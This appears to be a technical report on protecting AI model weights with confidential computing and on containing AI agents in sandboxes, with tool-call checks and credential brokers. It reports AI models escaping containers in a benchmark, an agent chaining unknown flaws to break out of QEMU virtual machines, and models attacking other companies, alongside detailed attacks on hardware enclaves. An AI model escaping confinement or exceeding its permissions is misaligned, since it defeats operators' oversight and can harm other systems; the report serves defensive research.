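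During startup, the hardware measures the code by calculating a hash of it, which would change if even one byte of the program changed. A matching hash helps only someone who knows what the program does, and each party has reason to doubt a program that another party built. The hospital might worry that the company had added code to save prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic would let all parties audit the source code. With a reproducible build, in which the same source always produces the same file, the hospital can also build the program itself and compare the results.

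The processor signs its measurements with a key that the manufacturer has certified. The GPU needs a separate check, which *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes for Nvidia's H100. Nvidia burns a unique secret into each GPU during manufacture. At startup, the GPU combines this secret with measurements of its firmware to derive the key that signs its reports. Software in the protected virtual machine collects a chain of five certificates for that key. It replaces the root certificate with its own copy, in case a compromised driver supplied a false one, and checks with Nvidia whether any of the others have been revoked. It then requests the GPU's report, which contains 64 measurement records, and compares each record with the value Nvidia expects. The GPU fails the check if any record doesn't match.

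Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design in which the virtual machine then requests the model's key by sending its evidence to a key broker outside the provider's control. The broker passes the evidence to a verifier, which compares it with known-good values and may also use Intel's or Nvidia's checking service. If everything matches, the virtual machine receives a token and exchanges it for the key. These messages travel over the provider's network, so the key needs protection on the way. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the virtual machine includes a temporary public key in its signed report, and the key service uses that public key to encrypt the model's key so that only that virtual machine can decrypt it.

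The virtual machine copies the encrypted weights from storage and decrypts them in its protected memory. An H100 GPU can't read that memory directly, so software on the CPU encrypts the weights again, with a session key it shares with the GPU, and places them in a staging buffer in ordinary memory that both can reach. The GPU fetches the weights, checks that nobody has altered them and decrypts them into a protected region of its own memory. Each channel also counts its messages, so the provider can't resend an old one. Answers return by the same route.

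To protect the hospital's prompts as well, its software can check the virtual machine's report and encrypt each prompt so that only the virtual machine can read it. If the encrypted connection ends at the provider's gateway instead, the provider can read every prompt, however secure the hardware is.

| Step | Model owner can see | Data owner can see | Cloud operator can see | Hardware maker can see |
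|---|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Weights and key | Nothing | Encrypted files and their size | Nothing |
| Start and measurement | Software image | Software image, if the owner shares it | Software image, size of the machine, start time | Nothing |
| Attestation | Signed reports | Signed reports, on request | Traffic to and from the verifier | Which devices someone is checking, if the verifier uses the maker's online service |
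| Key release | A record of each release | Nothing | An encrypted message, or the key itself if the operator runs the key service | Nothing |
| Decryption and transfer to the GPU | Nothing new | Nothing | Ciphertext, timing, some details of commands | Nothing |
| Answering requests | Nothing, unless the software logs prompts | Its own prompts and answers | Encrypted traffic, its timing and volume | Nothing |

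The hardware maker sees the least, but the whole arrangement depends on it, because anyone who stole its signing keys could forge reports for protected machines that don't exist.

### Where to keep the key

The easiest place to keep the key is the cloud provider's own key management service, which may already be able to check the provider's attestation reports. But then the provider has both the encrypted weights and a way to decrypt them. Someone who took over the AI company's administrator account could also edit the access policy to give themselves permission to decrypt the weights, then download them without attacking a processor.

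The company can instead run the key service on its own machines, but building a secure service and checking the reports correctly are difficult. It can also run the service inside a TEE, so that the key never exists anywhere else. Some TEEs based on virtual machines have no permanent storage, so a key service in one of them might have to run without interruption to avoid losing its keys. For an especially dangerous model, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights.

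The company must also revoke approval for old versions of the software. Otherwise, an attacker who controls the host could start an approved image with a known flaw, let it obtain the key using a genuine attestation report, and then exploit the flaw.

### Protected accelerators and bridged ones

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare two ways of including an accelerator. With native support, the accelerator is itself a TEE. It decrypts data internally, turns off debugging tools and performance counters during the computation, and signs its own report. Ideally, it would also fetch the model's key itself, so that the CPU only passed on ciphertext. The H100 relies on a second TEE on the CPU, which handles the decrypted weights on their way to the GPU. Breaking the CPU's protection therefore exposes the weights even if the GPU has no flaws.

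An operator whose accelerators lack these features can bridge them to a TEE on the CPU. The hardware might allow only the TEE's processor cores to reach the accelerator, or the operator might treat an entire virtual machine, with the accelerator attached, as the TEE. The second option is simpler but exposes a whole operating system to attack. Either way, data travels unencrypted between the CPU and the accelerator, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that the approach is "not airtight". The accelerator still needs memory protection and a way to disable debugging.

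Bridging can keep out an intruder who has taken over the host's software. It is a poor defence against the operator, who could tap the connection. An accelerator that can't sign a report also can't show that it is genuine. A company that sends its weights to someone else's data centre should insist on native support.

### Models that span several GPUs

Early versions of Nvidia's software let a protected virtual machine use only one H100, which ruled out any model too large for a single GPU. Nvidia later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one customer all the connected GPUs in a server. It encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but leaves NVLink traffic between the GPUs unencrypted for speed. The customer has to trust that nobody is tapping those links or the switches that join them.

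Gu and colleagues explain that encrypting this traffic would require a separate key for each pair of GPUs, so a server with eight GPUs would need 28 keys. The sending GPU would encrypt its data and leave it in a small unprotected part of memory, and the receiving GPU would copy it from there and decrypt it.

Nvidia's newer Blackwell GPUs encrypt NVLink traffic in hardware, as *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes. On one model, the B300, the provider can divide a server's GPUs into sets of one, two, four or eight for different customers, who then share the switches. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) points out that a customer can verify the CPU and the GPUs, but not the program that controls the switches, its settings or the routes it has set. Encryption should keep a misdirected transfer unreadable, but the customer still has to trust the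 provider to connect the right GPUs.

### What outsiders found in Nvidia's design

Nvidia has published little about how its protection works, and most of the software is closed. Gu and colleagues pieced the design together from patents, talks and the open parts of the driver. They modified the driver to record its communication with the GPU, and replaced an encryption library with their own version to observe the closed parts indirectly. Their experiments used one H100 in a virtual machine protected by AMD's SEV-SNP.

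Much of what Gu and colleagues found is reassuring. The CPU and GPU derive 44 separate session keys rather than relying on one, and a firewall hides most of the GPU's control registers from the host. Gu and colleagues read all 4.2 million register positions with the protection off and then on. The share that returned a value fell from 7.94% to 0.02%, or 1,042 positions. Nobody has established what most of these remaining registers do, and Gu and colleagues want Nvidia to explain why they need to stay visible.

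They then examined six routes that data takes between CPU and GPU, and found several leaks:

- The driver encrypts the commands it sends to the GPU's control processor, but not the headers or the pointers that mark the next command in the queue. The host could change the pointers to repeat, reorder or skip commands, although it couldn't forge one.
- Large transfers on one route take noticeably longer than small ones, so their timing gives away something about their size.
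- The driver signs its commands to erase GPU memory, but doesn't encrypt them. The signal that erasure has finished has no protection at all, so a malicious host could tamper with it.

The command queue is easy to find. A table of memory addresses begins with its own address, so an attacker can search memory page by page for one whose first number is the page's own address.

None of these experiments recovered weights or prompts. The sixth route, through Nvidia's CUDA software, is a greater concern because it carries both. Gu and colleagues saw this software fetch encryption keys, but they couldn't confirm that it protects everything it sends. Even basic facts about the design are uncertain. For example, Nvidia assigned attestation to one of the GPU's security processors in a talk but to a different one in its patents. Gu and colleagues reported their findings to Nvidia's security team.

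### What the protection costs

Once the weights are in GPU memory, the GPU computes with them unencrypted, so the arithmetic hardly slows down. The slowdown comes from encrypting transfers. *The Serialized Bridge* summarises earlier studies of H100s similarly, reporting that heavy computation runs at close to normal speed but heavy data transfer is slower. The GIFT-CC tests described earlier fit this pattern, since the largest loss of throughput came mostly from encrypted traffic between CPU and GPU.

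Loading a model also moves a lot of data. Transferring 70 GB over a 32 GB per second connection takes about 2.2 seconds, but it would take 14 seconds if the CPU could encrypt only 5 GB per second. That delay is minor for a server that keeps one model loaded for weeks, but serious for a pool that changes models in the middle of an answer.

A newer approach, Trusted I/O, would let an approved GPU read the virtual machine's memory directly over an encrypted link, which would remove the need for the staging buffer and software encryption. Both the CPU and the GPU have to support it. According to Gu and colleagues, Linux gained initial support in February 2026, when Nvidia's driver still relied on staging buffers.

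### Reading encrypted memory with a $1,000 device

An attacker with physical access can exploit a weakness in the encryption of main memory. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a small circuit board between a server's processor and one of its memory modules and recorded the traffic. Earlier work had estimated that such equipment would cost about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron.

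The recorded data was encrypted, but the encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always gives the same ciphertext. When the processor signs something, the signing program works through its secret key a few bits at a time and uses each group of bits to pick an entry from a table in memory. The attackers made a dictionary of the encrypted entries and watched which one the program picked. Each choice gave them a few more bits of the key. They also had to control the server's operating system, which an operator already does.

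The researchers used this method to extract an attestation key from an Intel processor that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. With the key, they could sign a report that made any computer look protected. They also passed Nvidia's attestation while running work with no protection, by presenting a report from an Nvidia GPU in a different computer as their own.

This may be worse for a model's owner than a leak from one server. If the key service accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker may be able to obtain the decryption key with a single compromised processor of their own, without breaking into the machine that runs the model.

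*TEE.fail* followed two attacks on older DDR4 memory, WireTap and Battering RAM. The Hacker News (2025) reports that WireTap needed about $1,000 of equipment and Battering RAM less than $50. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Intel repeats its position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD gives the same reason for planning no fix in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025). However, in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD lists updates from December 2025 against a different physical attack that it also considers out of scope.

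Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The makers can fairly answer that, under the limits they had already published, the technology keeps out a remote administrator but not a technician who can open the server. But many customers buy confidential computing so that they don't have to trust the operator, who has physical access.

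The weakness will probably last for years. Intel adopted deterministic encryption in its server processors to raise the limit on protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB, and has indicated that a software update can't change the encryption method. Chuang and colleagues suggest that owners release keys only to specific processors they know are in secure buildings. The GPU's own memory is a harder target because it sits inside the same package as the processor, and tapping it would risk destroying the chip.

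### Attacks that need only software

Other recent attacks don't require opening the server. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, an attack on AMD's SEV-SNP that begins in the motherboard's firmware. AMD's design treats this firmware as untrusted, yet relies on it to lock the settings that route memory traffic. Malicious firmware can leave them unlocked, which could let a cloud provider read a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation reports.

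*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's EPYC Milan processors that extracts the secret used to derive their attestation keys. An attacker with that secret could sign a report that the processor had the latest firmware, so requiring up-to-date firmware would not stop them.

Processor makers can't dismiss these attacks as physical ones. The attacks give an owner good reason to keep control of the key service and to be able to block a whole generation of processors quickly.

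### Protecting models on phones

The owner of a model that runs on phones doesn't know the people who use them, and a phone's operating system may have flaws. Most phones have Arm's TrustZone, which divides the processor into a normal world, for the operating system and apps, and a secure world, designed for small tasks such as storing keys. In *ASGARD*, Moon, Kim and colleagues note that the secure world typically has 10–32 MB of memory and no access to accelerators, so they run the model in a protected virtual machine instead.

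*FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) keeps TrustZone but makes it more flexible. The tests used an eight-billion-parameter model whose weights need 7.5 GB. TrustZone requires secure memory in large unbroken blocks, and finding 8 GB took 6.4 seconds. Processing a short prompt then took 30 seconds on the CPU, compared with 1.9 seconds for an unprotected version using the NPU.

FlexServe lets the operating system manage memory that it can't read. A monitor of about 4,500 lines of code blocks the operating system's access to individual pages and assigns them to the model. When other apps need memory, the operating system can reclaim pages after the model's software erases or encrypts their contents. The monitor switches the NPU between normal and protected use in 0.21 milliseconds.

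On average, FlexServe produced the first token ten times as fast as a simple TrustZone design and 2.4 times as fast as an improved one. It generated later tokens 3% more slowly than an unprotected system. Wu and colleagues ran these tests on a development board, not a phone. Like most such systems, FlexServe doesn't resist physical attacks. A compromised operating system can also still read what a user types into an ordinary app.

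### RAND's security levels

How much of this protection a model needs depends on who might try to steal it. A May 2024 RAND report on securing model weights, by Nevo and colleagues, introduced five security levels, each defined by the attackers it should stop.

| Level | Attackers that the defences should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professionals who make opportunistic attempts with moderate effort |
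| SL3 | Criminal organisations and insiders |
| SL4 | Leading state-backed groups in their routine operations |
| SL5 | The most capable states when the theft is a top priority |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that the RAND report strongly recommends confidential computing for SL4 and SL5, with three conditions: the TEE must resist physical attacks, generate the key to the weights and keep it inside, and run only prespecified, audited and signed code. At these levels, a company may also want to keep the weights encrypted from the start of training, so that even its own staff can't copy them.

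Server processors don't meet the first condition on their own, since Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from their threat models. An operator aiming for SL4 or SL5 therefore has to add guards, locked racks and checks on equipment before installation. RAND's 2026 data-centre design addresses SL5-level attackers.

### Why a verified machine can still do harm

Attestation shows which code a machine is running, but not that the code is safe. If an approved image contains a version of vLLM with an undiscovered flaw, the image's measurements will still match the expected values, and an attacker can exploit the flaw as easily as on any other server. Nvidia's *Trust & Threat Model* lists vulnerable serving code among the things that confidential computing doesn't protect against, along with a malicious image from the model's provider and an application that logs its users' prompts.

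The same limit applies to the model. In Pattern Labs and Anthropic's design, the measured program is a general loader that can run many models, so its hash doesn't identify the weights. A hash of the weights would show whether someone had swapped the model, but not whether the model would follow a planted instruction or pursue a task recklessly.

Confidential computing hides the workload from the host, but it doesn't stop the workload from sending data to any system it can reach. An agent in a protected virtual machine with an open internet connection could attack other companies, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's models did. To prevent that, the operator needs limits on outbound data that it enforces outside the virtual machine.

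Confidential computing may make a misbehaving agent harder to investigate. An operator can normally pause a sandbox and inspect its memory, but a protected machine's memory cannot be read from outside. Anyone who uses confidential computing for agents should therefore decide in advance what the software inside will record and who may read those records. The operator can still cut the machine's network connection or switch it off.

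## Running tools in containers and virtual machines

A tool sandbox protects the host from the commands and programs that a model writes, whereas a confidential virtual machine protects a workload from its host.

Programs usually escape a sandbox by exploiting software that it shares with its host. To open a file or use the network, a program must make a system call to the kernel. Linux has several hundred system calls, and a bug in the code behind any of them could let a program take over the kernel. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of this shared code a program inside can reach.

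### From restricted processes to separate machines

The lightest sandbox is an ordinary process with fewer rights. On Linux, seccomp limits which system calls the process can make, and Landlock limits which files it can open. The command starts at once because nothing has to boot. But every permitted system call runs code in the host's kernel, and useful programs need many system calls. Red Hat points out, for example, that blocking Linux's encryption interface would break libraries that programs use for secure connections.

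A container shares the host's kernel and depends on privileged software, such as Docker, to start and manage it. An attacker inside the container can look for a flaw in the kernel or that software, or for an excessive permission. In Help Net Security's *Docker introduces OCI-based Kits to package agents and their guardrails* (2026), Docker's president says that containers "weren't designed for the level of isolation AI agents demand".

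gVisor puts a second kernel between the program and the host. This kernel is an ordinary program that imitates Linux. According to Google Cloud's *Isolate workloads by using GKE Sandbox*, it handles most system calls itself, which limits direct access to the host's kernel. An attacker would normally have to break gVisor first and then find another flaw in the few host functions it uses. The cost is speed, because a call that goes through gVisor takes longer than a direct one.

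A full virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who exploits a bug in that kernel controls only the virtual machine. To escape it, the attacker also needs a flaw in the hypervisor. On Linux, that usually means a flaw in KVM, the part of the host's kernel that runs virtual machines, or in a program such as QEMU that emulates disks, network cards and screens. Each emulated device adds code that the attacker can target.

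A microVM leaves out most of these devices. Northflank, a hosting company, lists six in Firecracker: a network card, a disk, a memory adjuster, a direct link to the host, a serial console and a minimal keyboard controller. Firecracker still runs on KVM, so a flaw in KVM could affect both Firecracker and QEMU. Kata Containers, another widely used system, lets Kubernetes start a small virtual machine where it would normally start a container. Agent Sandbox's *Kata Containers Isolation* explains that the operator only has to change one setting.

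A separate physical machine shares no kernel or hypervisor with anything valuable. An attacker who controls it can reach other systems only over the network.

SoftwareSeni's *AI Agent Sandboxing Explained*, a guide from a software company, gives the start-up times and memory figures in this table.

| Method | Host software that code inside can reach | Start-up | Extra memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted process | Kernel, except for blocked system calls | No boot | Very little |
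| Container | Kernel, container software | No boot | Very little |
| gVisor | gVisor, then a small part of the kernel | Almost instant | Not given |
| Full virtual machine | KVM, many imitated devices and their libraries | Boots a whole operating system | A whole operating system |
| Kata Containers | KVM, fewer devices | 150–300 ms | 100–300 MB |
| Firecracker | KVM, six devices | About 125 ms | Under 5 MB |
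| Separate machine | None, only network services | Not given | A whole machine |

For an operator with many agents, memory probably matters more than start-up time. A thousand Firecracker microVMs add about 5 GB of memory use, while a thousand Kata sandboxes add 100–300 GB. Running that many at once is realistic. In a press release from the cloud company CoreWeave (2026), an engineer at IBM Research says his team's training runs start thousands of sandboxes in parallel at each step.

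### How often models escape from containers

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of whether AI models can break out of containers. The researchers, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, call the test SandboxEscapeBench. Each model gets a command line inside a container, which runs inside a virtual machine, so a model that escapes the container is still confined. To succeed, the model must read a file that is in the virtual machine but outside the container.

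The test has 18 scenarios, each with a known weakness that the researchers planted. Four involve Kubernetes and related management software, eight involve the container runtime or its settings, and six involve the kernel. Security experts rated each scenario's difficulty from 1 to 5. Each model made five attempts at each scenario, and the table shows how the two best models did in the first round of tests.

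| Difficulty | Scenarios | Typical weaknesses | Escapes by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 6 | A container with full privileges, or with access to Docker's controls | Nearly all attempts |
| 3 | 7 | One dangerous privilege, or a well-known flaw in the kernel or container software | 40% of attempts |
| 4–5 | 5 | Complex flaws in the kernel or Kubernetes tools | None |

Across all scenarios, GPT-5 escaped in 50% of attempts and Opus 4.5 in 49% (44 of 90). Opus 4.5 escaped 14 times at level 3 and never at levels 4 or 5, so it must have succeeded in all 30 attempts at the easiest levels. However, the paper later gives Opus 4.5's overall rate as 56%, so the exact figure is uncertain.

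Smaller models did much worse, with Claude Haiku 4.5 escaping 18% of the time. GPT-5.2, though newer than GPT-5, escaped only 27% of the time. It gave up early in 92% of its failures, so its low score may reflect a lack of persistence more than a lack of skill.

Within months, Marchand and colleagues added newer models to the paper, and one of them, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, escaped at least once in every scenario. The newer models could use 100 million tokens per attempt instead of 2.5 million, and success rates generally rose with the token limit, so the comparison with the older models isn't quite fair. Even so, the hardest scenarios went from no successes to at least one in five.

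Mythos Preview still failed 14 times, each time by crashing the sandbox. Crashes also accounted for about two-thirds of Claude Opus 4.6's failures. In a real deployment, a crash might alert the operator, and it would at least interrupt the agent.

The models also found four escape routes that the researchers hadn't planned. Two used the surrounding virtual machine's default login details, which anyone can look up. The researchers then had to close routes they had left open by accident, even though they were specialists building an escape test.

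All the planted weaknesses were already known, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would escape from a correctly configured, fully updated container. It does show that one careless setting can be enough to let a model escape, and many attempts cost only about a dollar. The paper cites advice from Britain's NCSC to treat a hypervisor as the minimum and also restrict the container inside it.

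### An agent against a virtual machine

*VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (Dinaburg, 2026) describes an informal test of breaking out of a virtual machine, which SandboxEscapeBench did not cover. Dinaburg ran the test at the security company Trail of Bits. He gave GPT 5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, an ordinary QEMU virtual machine on his own Linux computer and told it to get out and read a file on the host. After each success, he updated the host and let the agent try again. He later replaced QEMU with Firecracker.

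| Host software | Flaws the agent used | Fix available at the time | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debian 12, missing recent updates | A kernel flaw made public a few weeks earlier | Yes, from Debian | Host crashed after about an hour |
| The same, with the latest Debian kernel | Two flaws in libslirp, a library that provides networking | Yes, from the library's developers but not in Debian 12 | Escape |
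| Newest QEMU and libslirp, with unneeded features removed | Three previously unknown flaws and one in the kernel | Only for the kernel flaw | Escape after about 12 hours |
| Firecracker | – | – | Host crashed, no escape |

The agent crashed the host with its first attack and later escaped twice before Dinaburg switched to Firecracker. He counts all three as escapes because he has no doubt that the agent would have got the first attack working with a little more time.

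The second round shows a weakness in the usual way of installing updates. Dinaburg had installed every update Debian offered, but Debian 12 still included an old version of libslirp with a publicly registered flaw. The library's developers had also fixed another bug without labelling it as a security problem, and the agent worked out that the two could be combined. Similarly, the kernel developers had fixed the flaw in the third round, but nobody had recognised it as a security issue.

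Many operators install kernel and hypervisor updates only when a distributor marks them as urgent. That policy is risky if an agent can read the developers' public list of changes and work out which bugs are useful to an attacker. An operator who hosts such agents should install the developers' own releases as they come out, even though newer software is sometimes less stable.

Updates could not have prevented all of the third attack, because three of the four flaws it used were unknown. The main protection against unknown flaws is to reduce the amount of code an attacker can reach. Dinaburg had already compiled QEMU with only the features he needed, but the agent still escaped. A few features can still depend on a lot of code, and he had not heard of libslirp before the agent attacked it. He warns that even an ordinary feature such as a display gives an attacker more to target.

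### A microVM compared with a network filter

A sandbox can leak data through its network connection even if nothing escapes from it. In July 2026, Red Hat compared a Kata microVM with OpenShell as protection for a coding agent. OpenShell is an Nvidia program that restricts a process with seccomp and Landlock and allows network connections only to approved addresses. Red Hat also tested OpenShell inside a microVM.

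The company ran two attacks itself instead of waiting for a model to attempt them. One read the access keys and settings stored in the agent's environment and sent them to a server that stood in for an attacker's. The other used Copy Fail, a kernel flaw that had gone unnoticed for nine years. Linux keeps recently used files in memory, and containers built from the same image share those copies. Copy Fail let a program alter a copy it was only allowed to read, so another container would read the altered file.

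| Protection | Sending out secrets | Kernel attack |
|---|---|---|
| MicroVM only | Secrets leaked | Contained |
| OpenShell only | Blocked | Altered a file seen by another container |
| Both | Blocked | Contained |

The result is unsurprising, since Red Hat chose one attack for each kind of protection and sells software for running them together. Two attacks also show little about how strong either protection is. But the test does provide a concrete example of seccomp and Landlock failing against a kernel flaw. The program needed only two permissions that seemed harmless, one to read the file and one to use the encryption interface.

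Red Hat adds that OpenShell's filter shares a kernel with the agent it restricts, so a kernel attack might be able to alter the filter too. Running both inside one microVM protects the host, but they still share the microVM's kernel, so it would be safer to run the filter outside the microVM.

### What cloud providers and AI developers use

Large providers mostly run code written by models under stronger isolation than a plain container. InfoQ (2026) compares four of them. Google uses gVisor in its Kubernetes service, Microsoft uses small virtual machines on its Hyper-V hypervisor, and AWS uses Firecracker. Cloudflare uses containers, with a lighter method for small programs. Marchand and colleagues say that much open-source agent software and many tools that developers run on their own computers still rely on standard Docker containers.

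According to its own pages, Google Cloud now offers microVMs as an alternative to gVisor. Microsoft's *Pod Sandboxing (preview) with Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS)* lists a default of 2 GB of memory and one processor core per sandbox. At that default, a thousand idle sandboxes would reserve 2 TB of memory.

Google also has a quicker service, Cloud Run sandboxes, which starts a sandbox inside a program's existing cloud instance. According to @IT's *ミリ秒起動・追加コストゼロでAI生成コードを隔離実行 「Cloud Run sandboxes」公開* (2026), Google started, used and stopped 1,000 sandboxes with an average response time of 500 milliseconds. Code inside can't read the main program's environment settings or use the internet unless the developer allows it. Safe defaults like these are useful because models reliably exploit careless settings, as SandboxEscapeBench found.

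AWS introduced a version of Lambda for agents in June 2026. Its *Run isolated sandboxes with full lifecycle control* describes Firecracker microVMs that keep their files and running programs between commands, so an agent can pause and continue later. AI developers are starting to build on services like this. Classmethod's *[Update] AWS Lambda MicroVMs for validating untrusted code in a sandbox environment* notes that AWS's documentation includes a design for running the sandboxes of Anthropic's Claude agents on these microVMs. The harness and the sandbox can therefore belong to different companies.

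AWS followed this with Nitro Sandboxes, launched on 9 November 2026. A company that wants microVMs on a rented virtual server normally has to run one virtual machine inside another, which many cloud servers don't support. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM*, explains that a Nitro Sandbox instead runs beside the rented server, using part of its processors and memory. AWS's own hypervisor, Nitro, separates the two. Each sandbox has its own kernel, and AWS charges nothing beyond the price of the server.

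Customers can choose between two modes. Isolated mode protects the server and its other workloads from the sandbox. Confidential mode also protects the sandbox from the server's administrators, and can use attestation to obtain keys as described in the previous section. Isolated mode seems better for most agents, because the operator may need to inspect the sandbox.

InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) lists limits from AWS's documentation. A server can host at most five sandboxes per virtual processor, and sandboxes get only half the computing power on servers whose cores run two threads at once. Sandboxes also can't use a GPU directly, and Firecracker has the same restriction, so an agent that trains models needs a different kind of virtual machine or a separate GPU server.

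Nitro Sandboxes also don't control which websites an agent may contact, so Cross (2026), in *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation*, advises customers to restrict outbound connections separately.

### Are virtual machines still enough?

Dinaburg concludes that we can no longer assume a virtual machine will contain a sufficiently advanced agent. Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) agrees, saying "It won't work". Others draw milder conclusions from the same test. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) treats it as a reason to use simpler virtual machines and install fixes faster. Edera, which sells a stronger form of isolation, argues in *"Isolation" isn't a security property. It's a spectrum* that isolation comes in degrees.

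The test conditions favoured the agent. It started on the host and connected to the virtual machine from there, so it could find out which software the host was running. An agent confined to the virtual machine would have to guess or probe. Dinaburg had also turned off the host's protections against processor flaws, though the agent's attempt to exploit this was too unreliable to use. Whenever the agent crashed the computer, he restarted it and let the agent continue.

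Restarts help an attacker because an exploit for a complex flaw often fails several times before it works, and each failure can crash the machine. Many cloud systems automatically restart a crashed host and resume its work, which gives an agent the same help that Dinaburg gave. An operator could instead treat every such crash as a possible attack, stop the agents running on that host and examine the logs before resuming the work. This would be inconvenient if hosts often crashed for other reasons.

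Simpler virtual machines probably help a great deal, since the agent didn't escape from Firecracker, which is far smaller than QEMU. But this was one informal test, and the crash suggests that the agent could still reach at least one serious flaw on the host. Firecracker's small size also doesn't protect against bugs in KVM.

AWS's Nitro hypervisor goes further by running networking and storage on separate computers inside the same enclosure, according to AWS's director of security in an interview that Vaughan-Nichols quotes. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the networking code, like the one in libslirp, would then control one of those computers but not the processors that run customers' programs. AWS has also introduced a component and used mathematical proof to verify that it isolates virtual machines, as Saidi describes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*. Such a proof is much stronger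 evidence than a failed attack, but it covers only that component and the properties its designers specified.

Faster patching would have stopped the first two attacks on QEMU. It would also have removed one of the four flaws used in the third, and the agent might have needed much longer without it. However, patching can't fix flaws that only the attacker knows about, and the test suggests an agent can find several of these in half a day.

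A dedicated host limits what an agent can reach after escaping its sandbox, though it doesn't make escape harder. At AWS's limit of five sandboxes per virtual processor, a server with 96 virtual processors could hold 480 sandboxes. An agent that broke the hypervisor there might be able to read the files in the other 479. On a host that runs only one agent and stores no credentials, it would find little beyond its own files. Giving every agent its own host is too expensive for most services, but an operator could group sandboxes by customer and reserve separate hosts for security tests and the most capable models.

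For ordinary coding agents, a microVM on a well-maintained host still looks reasonable, since an attacker would need rare flaws and probably several attempts. If a model is good at hacking and has many hours to try, the operator should plan for the virtual machine to fail. The host then needs to be as isolated as the sandbox, because its network connections are the agent's next way out. OpenAI's models got out through the package service and didn't need a hypervisor flaw.

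## Checking tool calls and holding credentials

A sandbox can't stop an agent from misusing a tool that its operator gave it. An agent that pays a company's bills needs a way to move money, and it can pay the wrong person without leaving the sandbox. Operators therefore put a program between the model and its tools to check each call, and keep passwords and keys where the model can't reach them.

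### From a proposed call to a result

Suppose a clerk asks an agent to pay an invoice that a supplier has sent as a file. The agent reads the file and proposes a payment of $4,200. In a well-separated deployment, the payment goes through these steps:

1. The model writes a tool call, which is text naming the payment tool, the account and the amount.
2. The harness parses the text and rejects it if it doesn't match the tool's format.
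3. A policy engine compares the call with the operator's rules and allows or refuses it.
4. A credential broker adds the company's bank key to the request. The key never enters the sandbox or the model's context.
5. The payment tool sends the request to the bank.
6. The harness adds the bank's reply to the model's context as untrusted data, because a stranger may have written part of it.

The vault and proxy in Anthropic's hosted agents, described earlier, are a credential broker. For Git, the version control system, Anthropic uses the access token to copy the repository and set up the connection while the sandbox is starting. The agent can then fetch and submit code without handling the token. Leaving tokens with narrow permissions inside the sandbox would have meant guessing what Claude can't do with them, and that guess could become wrong as Claude improves. Anthropic's *New in Claude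 Managed Agents* describes a variant from the hosting company Vercel, in which a firewall around the sandbox adds credentials to requests as they leave.

A broker stops an agent from stealing a key but not from misusing it. If the policy engine approves a bad payment, the broker adds the key as usual.

The request also mustn't change between the check and the payment. *SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) ties each approval to one exact request. A gateway writes the recipient, user, session and other details in a fixed format and uses a secret key to calculate a short code from them. The policy engine approves that code. A separate program, the only one that can call the outside service, recalculates the code and checks that the approval is recent and unused. If a hijacked agent changes the recipient after approval, the codes no longer match and the request fails.

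### Can an agent get around the checks?

A mediator like this should meet the three requirements of a reference monitor. *Causality Laundering* (2026) describes a proxy called ARM that aims to meet them. ARM checks every call because it is the only route between the model and its tool server. ARM runs in a separate process, so the agent can't alter it. To make verification easier, ARM applies four layers of fixed rules that engineers can test one at a time. Any layer can refuse a call.

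The usual weakness of checking tool calls is that the agent may have another route to the tool. AWS says its gateway for agents refuses every call that no policy allows. But the gateway covers only the traffic that goes through it, and an agent with a command line and an open network connection could try to contact the same service directly. Keeping the key in the broker helps, because a direct call without the key should fail.

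A command line is also the hardest tool to check. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor placed where the harness dispatches tool calls sees only the actions the agent declares. A call to run a Python script, for example, doesn't list the files the script will read.

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) solves much of this problem by observing what a command does before letting it take effect. It runs the command on a temporary copy of the file system, records its system calls and holds back its network requests. It then translates the record into simple actions, such as "copy" or "upload", and checks them against a policy. If the policy allows every action, Tether keeps the file changes and releases the requests; otherwise it discards both.

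Tether also tracks where data has been. In one example, an agent is allowed to upload a status report to GitHub but not the company's inventory. The agent uploads the report, overwrites it with the inventory, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because the report file now carries the inventory's "sensitive" label.

On two benchmarks for coding agents, Tether stopped every attack within its scope and wrongly blocked 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks that break no rule about where data may go. It also excludes attacks through databases and background programs that Tether doesn't trace, although Tether can block all interactions with them.

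Tether's policies are written in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, so an engineer can prove, for instance, that an agent can't use the network after reading a sensitive file. The proof assumes that the kernel, the tracing software and the network proxy work correctly, and together they are much larger than the policy.

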